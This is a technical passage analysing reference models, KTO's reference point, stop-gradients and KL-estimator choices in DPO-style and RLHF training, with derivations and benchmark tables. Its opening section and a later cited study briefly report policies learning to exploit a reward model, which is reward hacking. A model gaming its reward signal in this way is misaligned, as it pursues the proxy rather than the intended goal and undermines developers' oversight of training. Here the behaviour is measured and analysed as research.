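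One result suggests that the reference model still makes training safer. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1–5% of the usual data in the supervised stage, DPO and another pairwise loss with a reference model did better than SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model.

A reference-free preference loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, while DPO corresponds to maximizing reward minus a KL penalty toward the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared these two objectives by training Pythia models to summarize with RLOO, which uses fresh samples from the policy. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty was stable, every run with the entropy bonus learned to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still exploited it at a twentieth of that rate and never beat its starting point.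 Where training with the entropy bonus was stable, runs without it did about equally well. Each setting had only one run, but the results fit their suggestion that SimPO, a reference-free loss, works offline partly because a fixed dataset limits how far the policy can go wrong.

### Adding a margin or clipping the reference gap

Adding a constant margin h to D_ref keeps every pair's weight higher for longer and raises the optimal D by h. Yuan and colleagues use h = 10. For a pair whose policy and reference gaps are equal, this margin raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.73 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.52 at β = 0.01.

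The paper's main proposal, HyPO, replaces D_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which never lowers a pair's weight. In the example with β = 0.1, the pair at −20 then starts with a weight of 0.88, while the pair at +20 keeps its weight of 0.5.

With the same starting model and hyperparameters, judges preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The full method, which adds the margin and uses a reference model already trained with SimPO, scored 8.9 points above DPO, averaged over the plain and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of two Llama 3 8B models. Without those two additions, the gain was 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the full method's gain.

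Clipping brings back some of the length problem, since D_ref is often negative only because the preferred response is longer. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the full method raised the plain win rate by 16.5 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 3.8, as one would expect if the responses became longer. The two measures didn't diverge like this on the other three models in the main experiment. Yuan and colleagues also warn that a negative D_ref may mean the label is wrong, and clipping then amplifies the error.

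### Using a stronger reference model

When the reference isn't the starting model, pairs begin training with different weights in the gradient. A pair's weight is large if the reference model gives the chosen response a larger log-probability margin over the rejected one than the policy does, and small if the margin is smaller.

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references and tuned β for each:

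| Model in training | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The reference models themselves scored 20.55 for Mistral and 34.40 for Llama, so the stronger reference wasn't always the better choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar to the model being trained. Mistral Instruct has the same base model as the model in the first row, and Tulu 2 comes from an earlier Llama. The reference and the trained model don't need the same tokenizer, since DPO uses only the probabilities of whole responses.

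The best β in the two successful combinations was 1, at least 50 times the best value with the model itself as reference. The formula for the optimum suggests why. If 75% of raters prefer y_w, the best D is about 110 above D_ref at β = 0.01 but only 1.1 above it at β = 1. A high β therefore makes DPO mostly copy the reference model's gaps, which is useful if the reference is better than the policy. This may be why the trained Mistral model scored almost exactly the same as its reference.

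### Using a further-trained copy

Pan and colleagues get a better reference without using an outside model. They train a model once with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the starting model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first run as the reference.

The second run initially concentrates on the pairs that the first run learned. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting model has D = −20 on each of three pairs. If the first run raised D to +20 on one pair, that pair's weight in the second run starts at 0.98. A pair that the first run left unchanged starts at 0.5, and one that it moved the wrong way, to −40, starts at 0.12.

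| Starting model | DPO | DPO with the DPO-trained reference | SimPO | DPO with the SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with β retuned for every run. Arena-Hard scores also rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because two epochs of ordinary DPO scored only 11.0 and 35.2 on the Llama models. The reference model seemed to help more when it had trained on the same pairs as the policy. With UltraFeedback split in half, a reference trained on the same half as the policy gave 13.9 and 14.1, and one trained on the other half gave 12.9 and 13.8, though the difference between 14.1 and 13.8 is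 too small to mean much.

HyPO and Pre-DPO seem to treat pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly in opposite ways. For the pair at −40, clipping D_ref at zero would raise the initial weight from 0.12 to 0.88. Yet both methods beat DPO, and the full form of HyPO also uses a further-trained reference. Both tend to keep weights high late in training. Pan and colleagues found that the average weight at the end of training was higher with Pre-DPO than with ordinary DPO. The gains may therefore come partly from weights fading more slowly across all pairs, rather than from picking the right pairs.

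### Updating the reference during training

TR-DPO (trust-region DPO), an earlier method from Gorbatovski's group, updates the reference model from the current policy during training. Replacing the reference with the policy resets the weight on each preference pair's gradient to 0.5, so pairs whose gradients had nearly vanished contribute to training again.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, TR-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.3 and 1.4 points with two Mistral models, and by 7.5 and 5.8 points with two Llama 3 models. SimPO did better than TR-DPO on both Mistral models and slightly worse on both Llama models. Other methods replace the reference model between stages of training. Liu, Fang and colleagues describe two such methods, which order the data from easy to hard and use the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They also cite a study of multi-turn mathematical reasoning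 in which a changing reference did better than a fixed one.

A moving reference also weakens the regularization. Suppose training reaches the optimum, copies the policy into the reference, and repeats this for n rounds on the same pairs. Each round adds log(p/(1 − p))/β to the gap, so the final gap is

$$D = D_{\text{ref}} + \frac{n}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where D_ref is the original reference model's gap. A single round with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/n has the same optimum. Real training stops well before the optimum, so the two needn't give the same model, but a fair test of a moving reference has to include fixed-reference runs with a lower β. Yuan and colleagues' search for DPO stopped at 0.01, and DPO's best value in two of Pan and colleagues' four settings was 0.005.

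## What does the reference point do inside the KTO loss?

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's soft value cancels. KTO uses one response at a time and compares its implied reward with the reference point z0. The value of z0 affects the size of each example's update but not its sign.

### The loss and the estimate of z0

Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss for one response as

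$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where r(y) is the implied reward and the weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. In theory, z0 is the KL divergence from the reference model, which equals the average implied reward of the policy's own responses:

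$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(y')]$$

With this definition, the soft value V(x) cancels in KTO too. At the optimum of KL-regularized training, βr(y) = R(y) − V(x). Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives βz0 = E[R] − V(x). Subtracting this from the first equation gives β(r(y) − z0) = R(y) − E[R], the reward minus the mean reward.

Computing this z0 would require slow sampling from the policy, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a microbatch (m examples that the software processes together) with the next prompt's response:

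$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right)$$

KTO pairs each prompt with the next example's response, and the last prompt with the first response. All m examples share the resulting reference point. KTO avoids pairing prompts with their own responses here because datasets often include those responses for being especially good or bad, which gives them extreme implied rewards.

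This estimate can differ a lot from the KL divergence. The estimate measures how much more likely the responses have become when paired with unrelated prompts, so it can stay near zero while the model learns better answers to particular prompts. It can also be too low if the model learns to avoid undesirable responses whatever the prompt.

Replacing negative averages with zero makes the estimate too high on average. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40, and their average is roughly normally distributed. The estimate then averages about 8 with four examples and 4 with sixteen. The documentation of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per step and warns that a large total batch doesn't make up for having too few examples in each step.

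The estimate also does not account for differences between prompts. *ToolRec* (2026), a paper on recommending queries to users of on-device assistants, accordingly defines the reference point as an average over the dataset. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to feedback on code and keeps a KL divergence as the reference point for whole responses.

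### How z0 changes the weights

Let u = β(r(y) − z0). With z0 detached, a gradient descent step follows

$$-\nabla L = \pm\,\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$$

with a plus sign for desirable responses and a minus sign for undesirable ones. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest, at 0.25, when r equals z0. For β = 0.1:

| Implied reward | Factor with z0 = 0 | Factor with z0 = 30 |
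|---|---|---|
| +30 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| −30 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |

As training succeeds, desirable responses tend to have higher implied rewards than undesirable ones, so raising z0 usually shifts weight toward desirable responses. For example, a desirable response at +30 and an undesirable one at −30 have equal weights when z0 = 0, but the desirable response has about 100 times as much weight when z0 = 30. This shift can change the direction of the total update even though no single example's contribution changes sign.

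In KTO, z0 can't reverse the average update even when raters disagree. If a share p of raters calls a response desirable and λ_D = λ_U = λ, the average weight is

$$\lambda\beta\,(2p-1)\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

so its sign depends only on the majority. In DPO, by contrast, the reference model can reverse the average update for a pair with mixed labels.

The effect of z0 also depends on β. The factor falls to half its peak when r is 1.76/β away from z0, which is about 18 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at β = 0.5, so moving z0 by 1 or 2 has little effect at β = 0.1.

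### Does a blunt increase in reward earn nothing?

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain intuitively why z0 helps. If the model raises the reward of a desirable response in a blunt way, the KL term also rises and the model makes no progress. The model therefore has to learn what specifically makes the response desirable.

The loss's value depends on r and z0 only through their difference, so if both rise from 0 to 30, u stays at zero and the loss doesn't change. But z0 is detached, so the gradient doesn't include an update's effect on z0. When r and z0 are both zero, the sigmoid's derivative in the gradient is 0.25 whether or not the update will raise z0.

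The rise in z0 affects only later weights, and for desirable responses it has the opposite effect of a penalty. If r reaches 30 while z0 stays at 0, the factor falls to 0.045 and learning slows. If z0 also reaches 30, the factor stays at 0.25 and training keeps raising the response's probability at full strength.

The intuition works better for undesirable responses. If a blunt change also raises one of these to +30, a z0 of 30 gives it a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.045, so training pushes it down harder. In general, adding the same amount to z0 and every implied reward leaves all the weights unchanged. Training can still separate desirable from undesirable responses as if the shared increase had not happened, but it has no particular tendency to undo that increase.

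### Ablations on Zephyr

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested several changes to the loss by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) tests difficult reasoning.

| Loss | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
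| KTO with z0 = 0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 57.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| KTO with log σ(u) instead of σ(u) | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with u instead of σ(u) | 57.3 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

Setting z0 = 0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by about four points but barely changed those on MMLU and HumanEval. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions, so four points would be only eight questions. Other small changes had effects of similar size. For example, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered BBH by 7.2 points and GSM8K by 1.5.

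Replacing σ(u) with u makes the value function linear, so z0 and the reference model's log-probability become additive constants in the loss and don't affect the gradient. Training raises the log-probability of every desirable response and lowers that of every undesirable one, without slowing down. This is the same as REINFORCE on a fixed dataset with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, which collapsed in the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues. The drop to 6.1 on BBH is therefore better evidence that saturation matters than that z0 does, since the run with z0 = 0 kept saturation and did far better.

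With log σ(u), the weight no longer fades when a response is far on the wrong side of z0. The average weight for mixed labels becomes proportional to p − σ(u), which reaches zero at

$$r = z_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So z0 can reverse the average update in this version, much as the reference model can in DPO. This version's scores were also close to DPO's.

To remove the reference model, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that it gives every response the same probability. Then r − z0 becomes log π(y|x) + H, where H is the entropy of the policy's responses. (Their formula has a minus sign before H, but the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus H, so subtracting it adds H.) The value of the reference point is crucial here. If a response has a log-probability of −200 and H is 200, the factor σ(1 − σ) in the gradient is 0.25. Without H, it would be about 0.000000002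 at β = 0.1, and the model would learn almost nothing from the response.

### Why these runs don't separate presence from value

The ablation compares a reference point fixed at zero with one that starts at zero but can rise and vary between microbatches. If the second does better, the cause could be its higher average, its changes over time, or the extra weight it gives to desirable responses.

A run with z0 fixed at its average value from an ordinary run would separate the effect of its level from the effect of its changes over time. A run with z0 = 0 and a higher λ_D would test whether z0 helps by shifting weight toward desirable responses. Existing results give a hint about the second test. If desirable responses are at +10 and undesirable ones at −10, raising z0 from 0 to 10 at β = 0.1 gives desirable responses 2.4 times as much weight as undesirable ones. Raising λ_D to 2 has a similar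 effect, but it lowered GSM8K to 43.0 and BBH to 45.3. If z0 helped, it probably either stayed well below 10 or did more than shift weight between the labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report how large z0 became. They say the estimate quickly approaches zero if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses. Developers can then set z0 to zero to save computation. Zephyr had been trained on a similar dataset but not on UltraFeedback, so this condition isn't strictly met.

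The KTO paper also recommends a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, because r − z0 tends to be much smaller in KTO, although most of its experiments use DPO's rate. If the implied rewards and z0 stayed within a few units of zero, z0 could hardly have changed the weights at β = 0.1, and much of the four-point difference could be noise. Hugging Face's trainer logs z0 as "kl", so this would be easy to check in later comparisons.

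### Fixing z0 at zero on other datasets

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared KTO with a loss called APO-zero-unpaired, which is KTO with z0 fixed at zero. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 18 epochs on each of four datasets and tested every checkpoint on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in score from the starting model:

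| Preferred response / rejected response | KTO, June test | z0 = 0, June test | KTO, August test | z0 = 0, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models, mostly weaker than Llama | −2.70 | −3.67 | +1.31 | +0.66 |
| Both from Llama | +1.28 | +1.31 | +2.70 | +3.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision / Llama's original | +1.47 | −1.49 | +4.12 | +1.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | −4.73 | −4.57 | −1.18 | +0.50 |

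KTO's advantage was clearest on the revised responses, at about three points on both tests. On the other datasets, the differences were at most 1.7 points and went in both directions, while scores typically varied by one or two points between checkpoints of the same run. KTO also took 40% to 54% longer to train, because estimating z0 takes extra computation.

Hugging Face recommends APO-zero-unpaired when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write. That should be true of GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, yet fixing z0 at zero did worse on them.

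Even the three-point difference may have little to do with z0. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also trained on intact pairs with APO-zero, a loss that adds the two unpaired losses together. On the revised responses, scores changed by +2.93 and +4.39 points with intact pairs, and by −1.49 and +1.13 with split pairs. The terms of the loss are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training procedure. One likely cause is that splitting the pairs doubled the number of examples, and so doubled the number of updates per epoch at the same batch size.

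The effect of z0 also reversed with intact pairs. Including the KL term instead of setting z0 = 0 reduced the gains on the revised responses to 0.79 and 2.92 points.

### Replacing the estimate with an average of implied rewards

The largest reported gains from a moving reference point come from diffusion language models, which write a response by gradually filling in masked tokens. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to these models in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. Computing the exact probability of a response is impractical for them, so the method uses noisy estimates of a lower bound on it. Its reference point is the detached mean of the implied rewards in the batch, each computed on a prompt's own response.

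They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct with batches of eight and measured how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's:

| β | Learning rate | Win rate with z0 = 0 | Win rate with the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000005 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.000001 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The batch mean did better in every setting, by 5.3 to 9.3 points. Jindal and colleagues call it a standard control variate that reduces variance, but that description doesn't quite fit, because subtracting a number inside a logistic function generally changes the expected gradient as well as its variance. They also prove that the batch mean minimizes the noise in the difference between each implied reward and the reference point. But adding any fixed constant to the batch mean leaves that noise unchanged, so the proof doesn't show why the mean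 itself should be the right value.

The reduction in noise is also small. If the noise is independent between examples, subtracting the mean over eight examples reduces its variance by only an eighth. The other explanation, that centering keeps examples in the region where the logistic function is steep, seems more likely to account for such large gains.

Unlike KTO's estimate, the batch mean can be negative. Suppose half the responses in a batch are desirable, with an implied reward of 0, and half are undesirable, with an implied reward of −40. At β = 0.1, a reference point of zero gives the desirable responses a gradient factor of 0.25 and the undesirable ones 0.018, while the batch mean of −20 gives both 0.105. Training with the batch mean therefore continues to lower the probability of the undesirable responses. If one label is more common, however, the mean moves toward the rewards of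 the responses with that label.

*Binary classifier optimization* (BCO) avoids this dependence on label frequencies. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) set the reference point δ to the midpoint between the average rewards of desirable and undesirable responses, which they track with a moving average. Their reward is βr, and the loss is −log σ(βr − δ) for desirable responses and −log σ(δ − βr) for undesirable ones.

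The choice of the reference point δ in BCO is derived from DPO. For any δ, the BCO losses for a pair's chosen and rejected responses add up to more than the pair's DPO loss, and the gap is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. If the chosen response has a reward of 3 and the rejected response has a reward of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO losses add up to 1.36 with δ = 0 and 0.63 with δ = 2.

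The midpoint also balances the weights. With δ = 0, the preferred response in this example has a weight of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.73, before multiplying by β. With δ = 2, both have a weight of 0.27. The shift therefore restores the equal weighting that DPO always has and that separate losses can lack.

In tests on two preference datasets, the shift improved both a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model and Mistral 7B. Jung and colleagues also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback by splitting GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses according to their helpfulness ratings. The shift raised StableLM's win rate against those responses from 12.2% to 13.8%. When they also reweighted the data to correct for differences between the prompts with each label, the shift raised the win rate from 14.8% to 16.2%. These gains don't necessarily carry over to KTO, because BCO uses log σ, which means its reference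 point can affect the direction of the average update when labels are mixed.

### Reference points with other meanings

*PIPA* (2025) interprets KTO as a classifier, which suggests another way to choose z0. Suppose desirable responses come from the policy and undesirable ones from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a given response is desirable are

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{undesirable}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{desirable}\,|\,x)}$$

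This matches r − z0 if z0 is the log-odds that a response to the prompt is undesirable, before looking at the response. If β is not 1, the log-odds are βz0 instead. At β = 0.1, a z0 of 30 would mean odds of about 20 to 1 that a response is undesirable.

On this interpretation, a developer could set z0 from the label frequencies. At β = 0.1, z0 would be 0 for balanced data and about 23 for data with ten undesirable responses to each desirable one. KTO instead raises the assumed odds that a response is undesirable as the policy moves away from the reference model, even though the labels stay the same.

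*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a KTO variant for unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers. Every example is undesirable, and the reference point measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on the response "I don't know". The loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(K-\beta r(y)\big)$$

where K is β times this divergence. If K is detached, the weight on the unwanted answer's score is −2σ(βr − K). At r = 0, raising K from 0 to 3 changes the weight from −1 to about −0.09. A detached K therefore doesn't train the model to answer "I don't know". It only makes unlearning slow down sooner as the model's probability of giving that response rises.

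## What would change if gradients flowed through these quantities?

Removing a stop-gradient leaves the value of the loss unchanged and adds one term to its gradient. If c is the detached quantity, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{undetached}} = \nabla L_{\text{detached}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\,\nabla c$$

The effect of this extra term ranges from none, for a group mean in a squared loss, to preventing all learning, for a live reference model in DPO.

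### A value network inside the policy loss

In the loss −(R − V) log π(y|x), the slope with respect to V is log π(y|x), which is negative because probabilities are below 1. Raising V therefore lowers the loss, whatever the reward was. With a log-probability of −100 and a reward of 1, the loss is 50 at V = 0.5 and −50 at V = 1.5, and the loss has no lower limit. V would rise past every possible reward, and training would then lower the probability of every response the model samples.

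PPO's loss uses an importance ratio ρ instead of the log-probability, so gradients through the baseline V would push it down instead of up. The slope of −ρ(R − V) with respect to V is ρ, which is positive, so gradient descent would lower V without limit and every sampled token would end up with a positive advantage. Clipping wouldn't prevent this, because a clipped ratio is still positive.

Also training the value network on its squared error would limit the drift but not remove it. If the squared error is weighted by c/2, the combined on-policy loss is smallest when V is 1/c below the expected return. With c = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, no advantage would then be negative. At λ = 1 this offset wouldn't bias the on-policy gradient, but it would add variance and make updates committal, meaning they would tend to raise the probability of whatever was sampled.

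### A group mean of regularized rewards

When rewards include a KL term, their group mean depends on trainable parameters. In the squared loss that measures the variance of these rewards, the gradient through the mean cancels, as it did earlier. Cao and colleagues show that this holds exactly for finite groups too, so detaching the mean doesn't change the loss's gradient.

The cancellation fails if the baseline isn't exactly the mean. Lowering it by δ, as AsymRE does, changes the squared loss to

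$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R + \delta)^2 = \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 + G\delta^2$$

If gradients flow through the mean, the shift δ only adds a constant and has no effect on training. δ adds imitation of the behavior policy only when a stop-gradient detaches the mean.

The product form, −(R_i − R̄) log π(y_i|x), also behaves differently. Here R_i contains −β log π(y_i|x), and if gradients flow through both R_i and R̄, the step gains the term

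$$-\frac{\beta}{G}\sum_i \big(\log\pi(y_i|x) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)$$

This term lowers the probability of responses that are more likely than the group's average and raises the probability of the others. On-policy, its expected value is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of an entropy bonus with coefficient β. A programmer who forgets to detach these rewards would therefore train on a different objective without getting an error message.

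### DPO with the live policy as its own reference

If the policy being trained also serves as DPO's reference model, every implied reward is log π − log π = 0. The loss is then log 2, about 0.693, for every pair and every setting of the parameters, so the gradient is zero.

Detaching the reference copy leaves the loss at 0.693 but gives it a gradient. Each step follows

$$-\nabla L = \frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

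Every pair would keep its starting weight of 0.5 (before multiplying by β), however far the policy had moved. The loss would stay constant even as the model changed.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives a way to see what this removes. It treats training on a pair as finished once the slope of the loss falls below a tolerance τ. With a fixed reference, that happens when the log-probability gap has grown by

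$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For β = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the slope falls to τ when Δ reaches about 46. With a detached live reference, Δ returns to zero at every step and the slope stays at β/2, so training never finishes by this criterion.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that when ordinary DPO strongly suppresses a rejected response, the pair's weight shrinks toward zero and learning stops for the preferred response as well. A loss that never saturates avoids this, but it also puts no limit on how far the rejected response's probability falls. As with the linear version of KTO, the update on a fixed dataset is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, which can collapse.

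The detached live reference makes more sense when the current policy generates both responses in each pair. The step is then β times RLOO's gradient for a group of two in which the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. The model is trained to improve on its own current responses, and a bad response appears in fewer pairs as it becomes less likely.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a detached live reference switches the penalty off, because the log-ratio is always zero. Resetting the reference less often weakens the penalty more gradually. As with DPO, k completed rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a coefficient of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches and found equivalent scores from the reward model but a significantly higher true reward with resets,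 so the route to the optimum evidently matters too.

A reference that slowly trails the policy can also help. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference. On question answering with a search engine, this raised GRPO's average score over seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### KTO's reference point

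In KTO, raising z0 increases the loss on desirable examples and lowers it on undesirable ones. Let w_i = λβσ(u_i)(1 − σ(u_i)) be the size of an example's weight. Without the stop-gradient, the descent step for a microbatch gains the term

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{undesirable}} w_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{desirable}} w_i\Big)\,\nabla \hat z_0$$

Where desirable examples have more total weight, letting gradients flow through ẑ0 would lower it. Since ẑ0 is the average log-ratio of responses paired with the wrong prompts, the model would learn to make desirable responses more likely for their own prompts without making them more likely for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this intuition for KTO, saying that a blunt increase in reward does not reduce the loss, but it describes the undetached loss better than the detached one they use.

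When undesirable examples have more weight, the term raises ẑ0. The model could then reduce its loss by making responses more likely after unrelated prompts, an unintended result.

How large the term gets depends on the balance of the microbatch. Suppose it has eight examples, β = 0.1, λ = 1, and every implied reward equals ẑ0, so that each weight is 0.025. With four examples of each kind, the extra term is zero. With seven desirable examples and one undesirable one, it is −0.15∇ẑ0. Spread over the eight mismatched pairs, this pushes each one down with a weight of about 0.019, nearly as large as the weight on a real example. (The term also vanishes whenever KTO replaces a negative average with zero.)

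Reweighting examples by label doesn't solve the problem within a microbatch. For data with ten undesirable examples to each desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising λ for desirable examples to about 10, which balances the total weights over the whole dataset if each undesirable example has a weight of 1. But 47% of random microbatches of eight would contain no desirable example and would push ẑ0 up with a net weight of 8. A microbatch with one desirable example would push ẑ0 down with a net weight of 3, and one with two would push it down with a net weight of 14.

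These swings are a plausible reason for the stop-gradient, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say they use "for more stable training". They give no measurements supporting this, and none of their ablations lets gradients flow through z0. The derivation suggests that doing so would make little difference in balanced microbatches early in training, and a larger difference when labels are skewed or after the weights of the two groups have diverged.

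### The KL penalty in the reward and in the loss

Detaching has its clearest consequences in the KL penalty. By the product rule, the gradient of the KL divergence has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The gradient of the expected log-ratio between the policy and the reference model has two parts. The first is the average of the log-ratio times the score, which is the gradient of the policy's log-probability. The second is the average score, which is zero. Subtracting a detached log-ratio from the reward produces the first part, so it gives the correct on-policy gradient. Adding the log-ratio to the loss and differentiating it produces only the second part, so on average the penalty has no effect.

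Letting gradients flow through the log-ratio penalty affects individual updates. The reference model's log-probability is a constant, so differentiating the penalty leaves only β times the score. This has the same effect as raising the baseline by β, both on-policy and off-policy.

The log-ratio, often called K1, is one of several estimates of the KL divergence. GRPO instead uses K3, which is u − 1 − log u with u = π_ref/π. K3 has the same average as K1 on-policy but is never negative and is usually less noisy. An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warned that differentiating such estimates usually gives the wrong gradient, and that several open-source releases differentiated them.

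Take the two-answer model with A at a probability of 0.8 and B at 0.2, and a reference model that gives each 0.5. A positive number in the table means that the penalty pulls A back toward 0.5:

| Penalty | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.222 |
| K1, detached in the reward | 0.222 |
| K1, differentiated in the loss | 0 |
| K3, differentiated in the loss | 0.300 |
| K3, detached in the reward | −0.078 |
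| K3 in both places | 0.222 |

Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which also pulls the policy toward the reference. In this example, putting K3 in the reward instead pushes the policy away from the reference. B has become rarer than under the reference model, so its K3 is larger than A's (0.58 versus 0.10), and subtracting it from B's reward makes B rarer still. Using K3 in both places supplies both terms of the product rule and restores the correct gradient.

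Zhang and Ba get both the correct value and the correct gradient from one term by multiplying the detached log-ratio by π/sg(π), whose gradient is the score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize GRPO's KL loss more generally in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, arguing that it is based on principles for estimating a number, whereas training needs a gradient from it.

### Training with each version

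Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with RLOO and fresh samples, trying values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the loss | stable, lower scores |
| K3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |

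When training with K1 in the loss was stable, it performed much like training without a penalty, as expected from a term whose expected gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that added variance caused the instability. The equivalence with a higher baseline supports this explanation at β = 1, where no response can have a positive weight if rewards are 1 and 0. The equivalence explains less about Llama, whose training was unstable even at β = 0.05.

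At β = 0.05, moving from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by a relative average of 6% on math and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But the two penalties may not be equally strong at the same β. Lower values of β gave better results with both methods, and the K3 runs stayed closer to the reference model by one measure, so K3 may have done worse partly because it constrained the model more.

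A further test makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. At β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with K1 in both the reward and the loss, and with K3 in both. Each of these setups gives the correct gradient. Both performed about as well as K1 in the reward alone, and all three beat K3 in the loss alone.

None of this shows that a KL penalty is worth having. On a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, Qwen3-4B did best without one. The penalty was more useful with old data. Asynchronous training on arithmetic puzzles, with β = 0.005, was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty.

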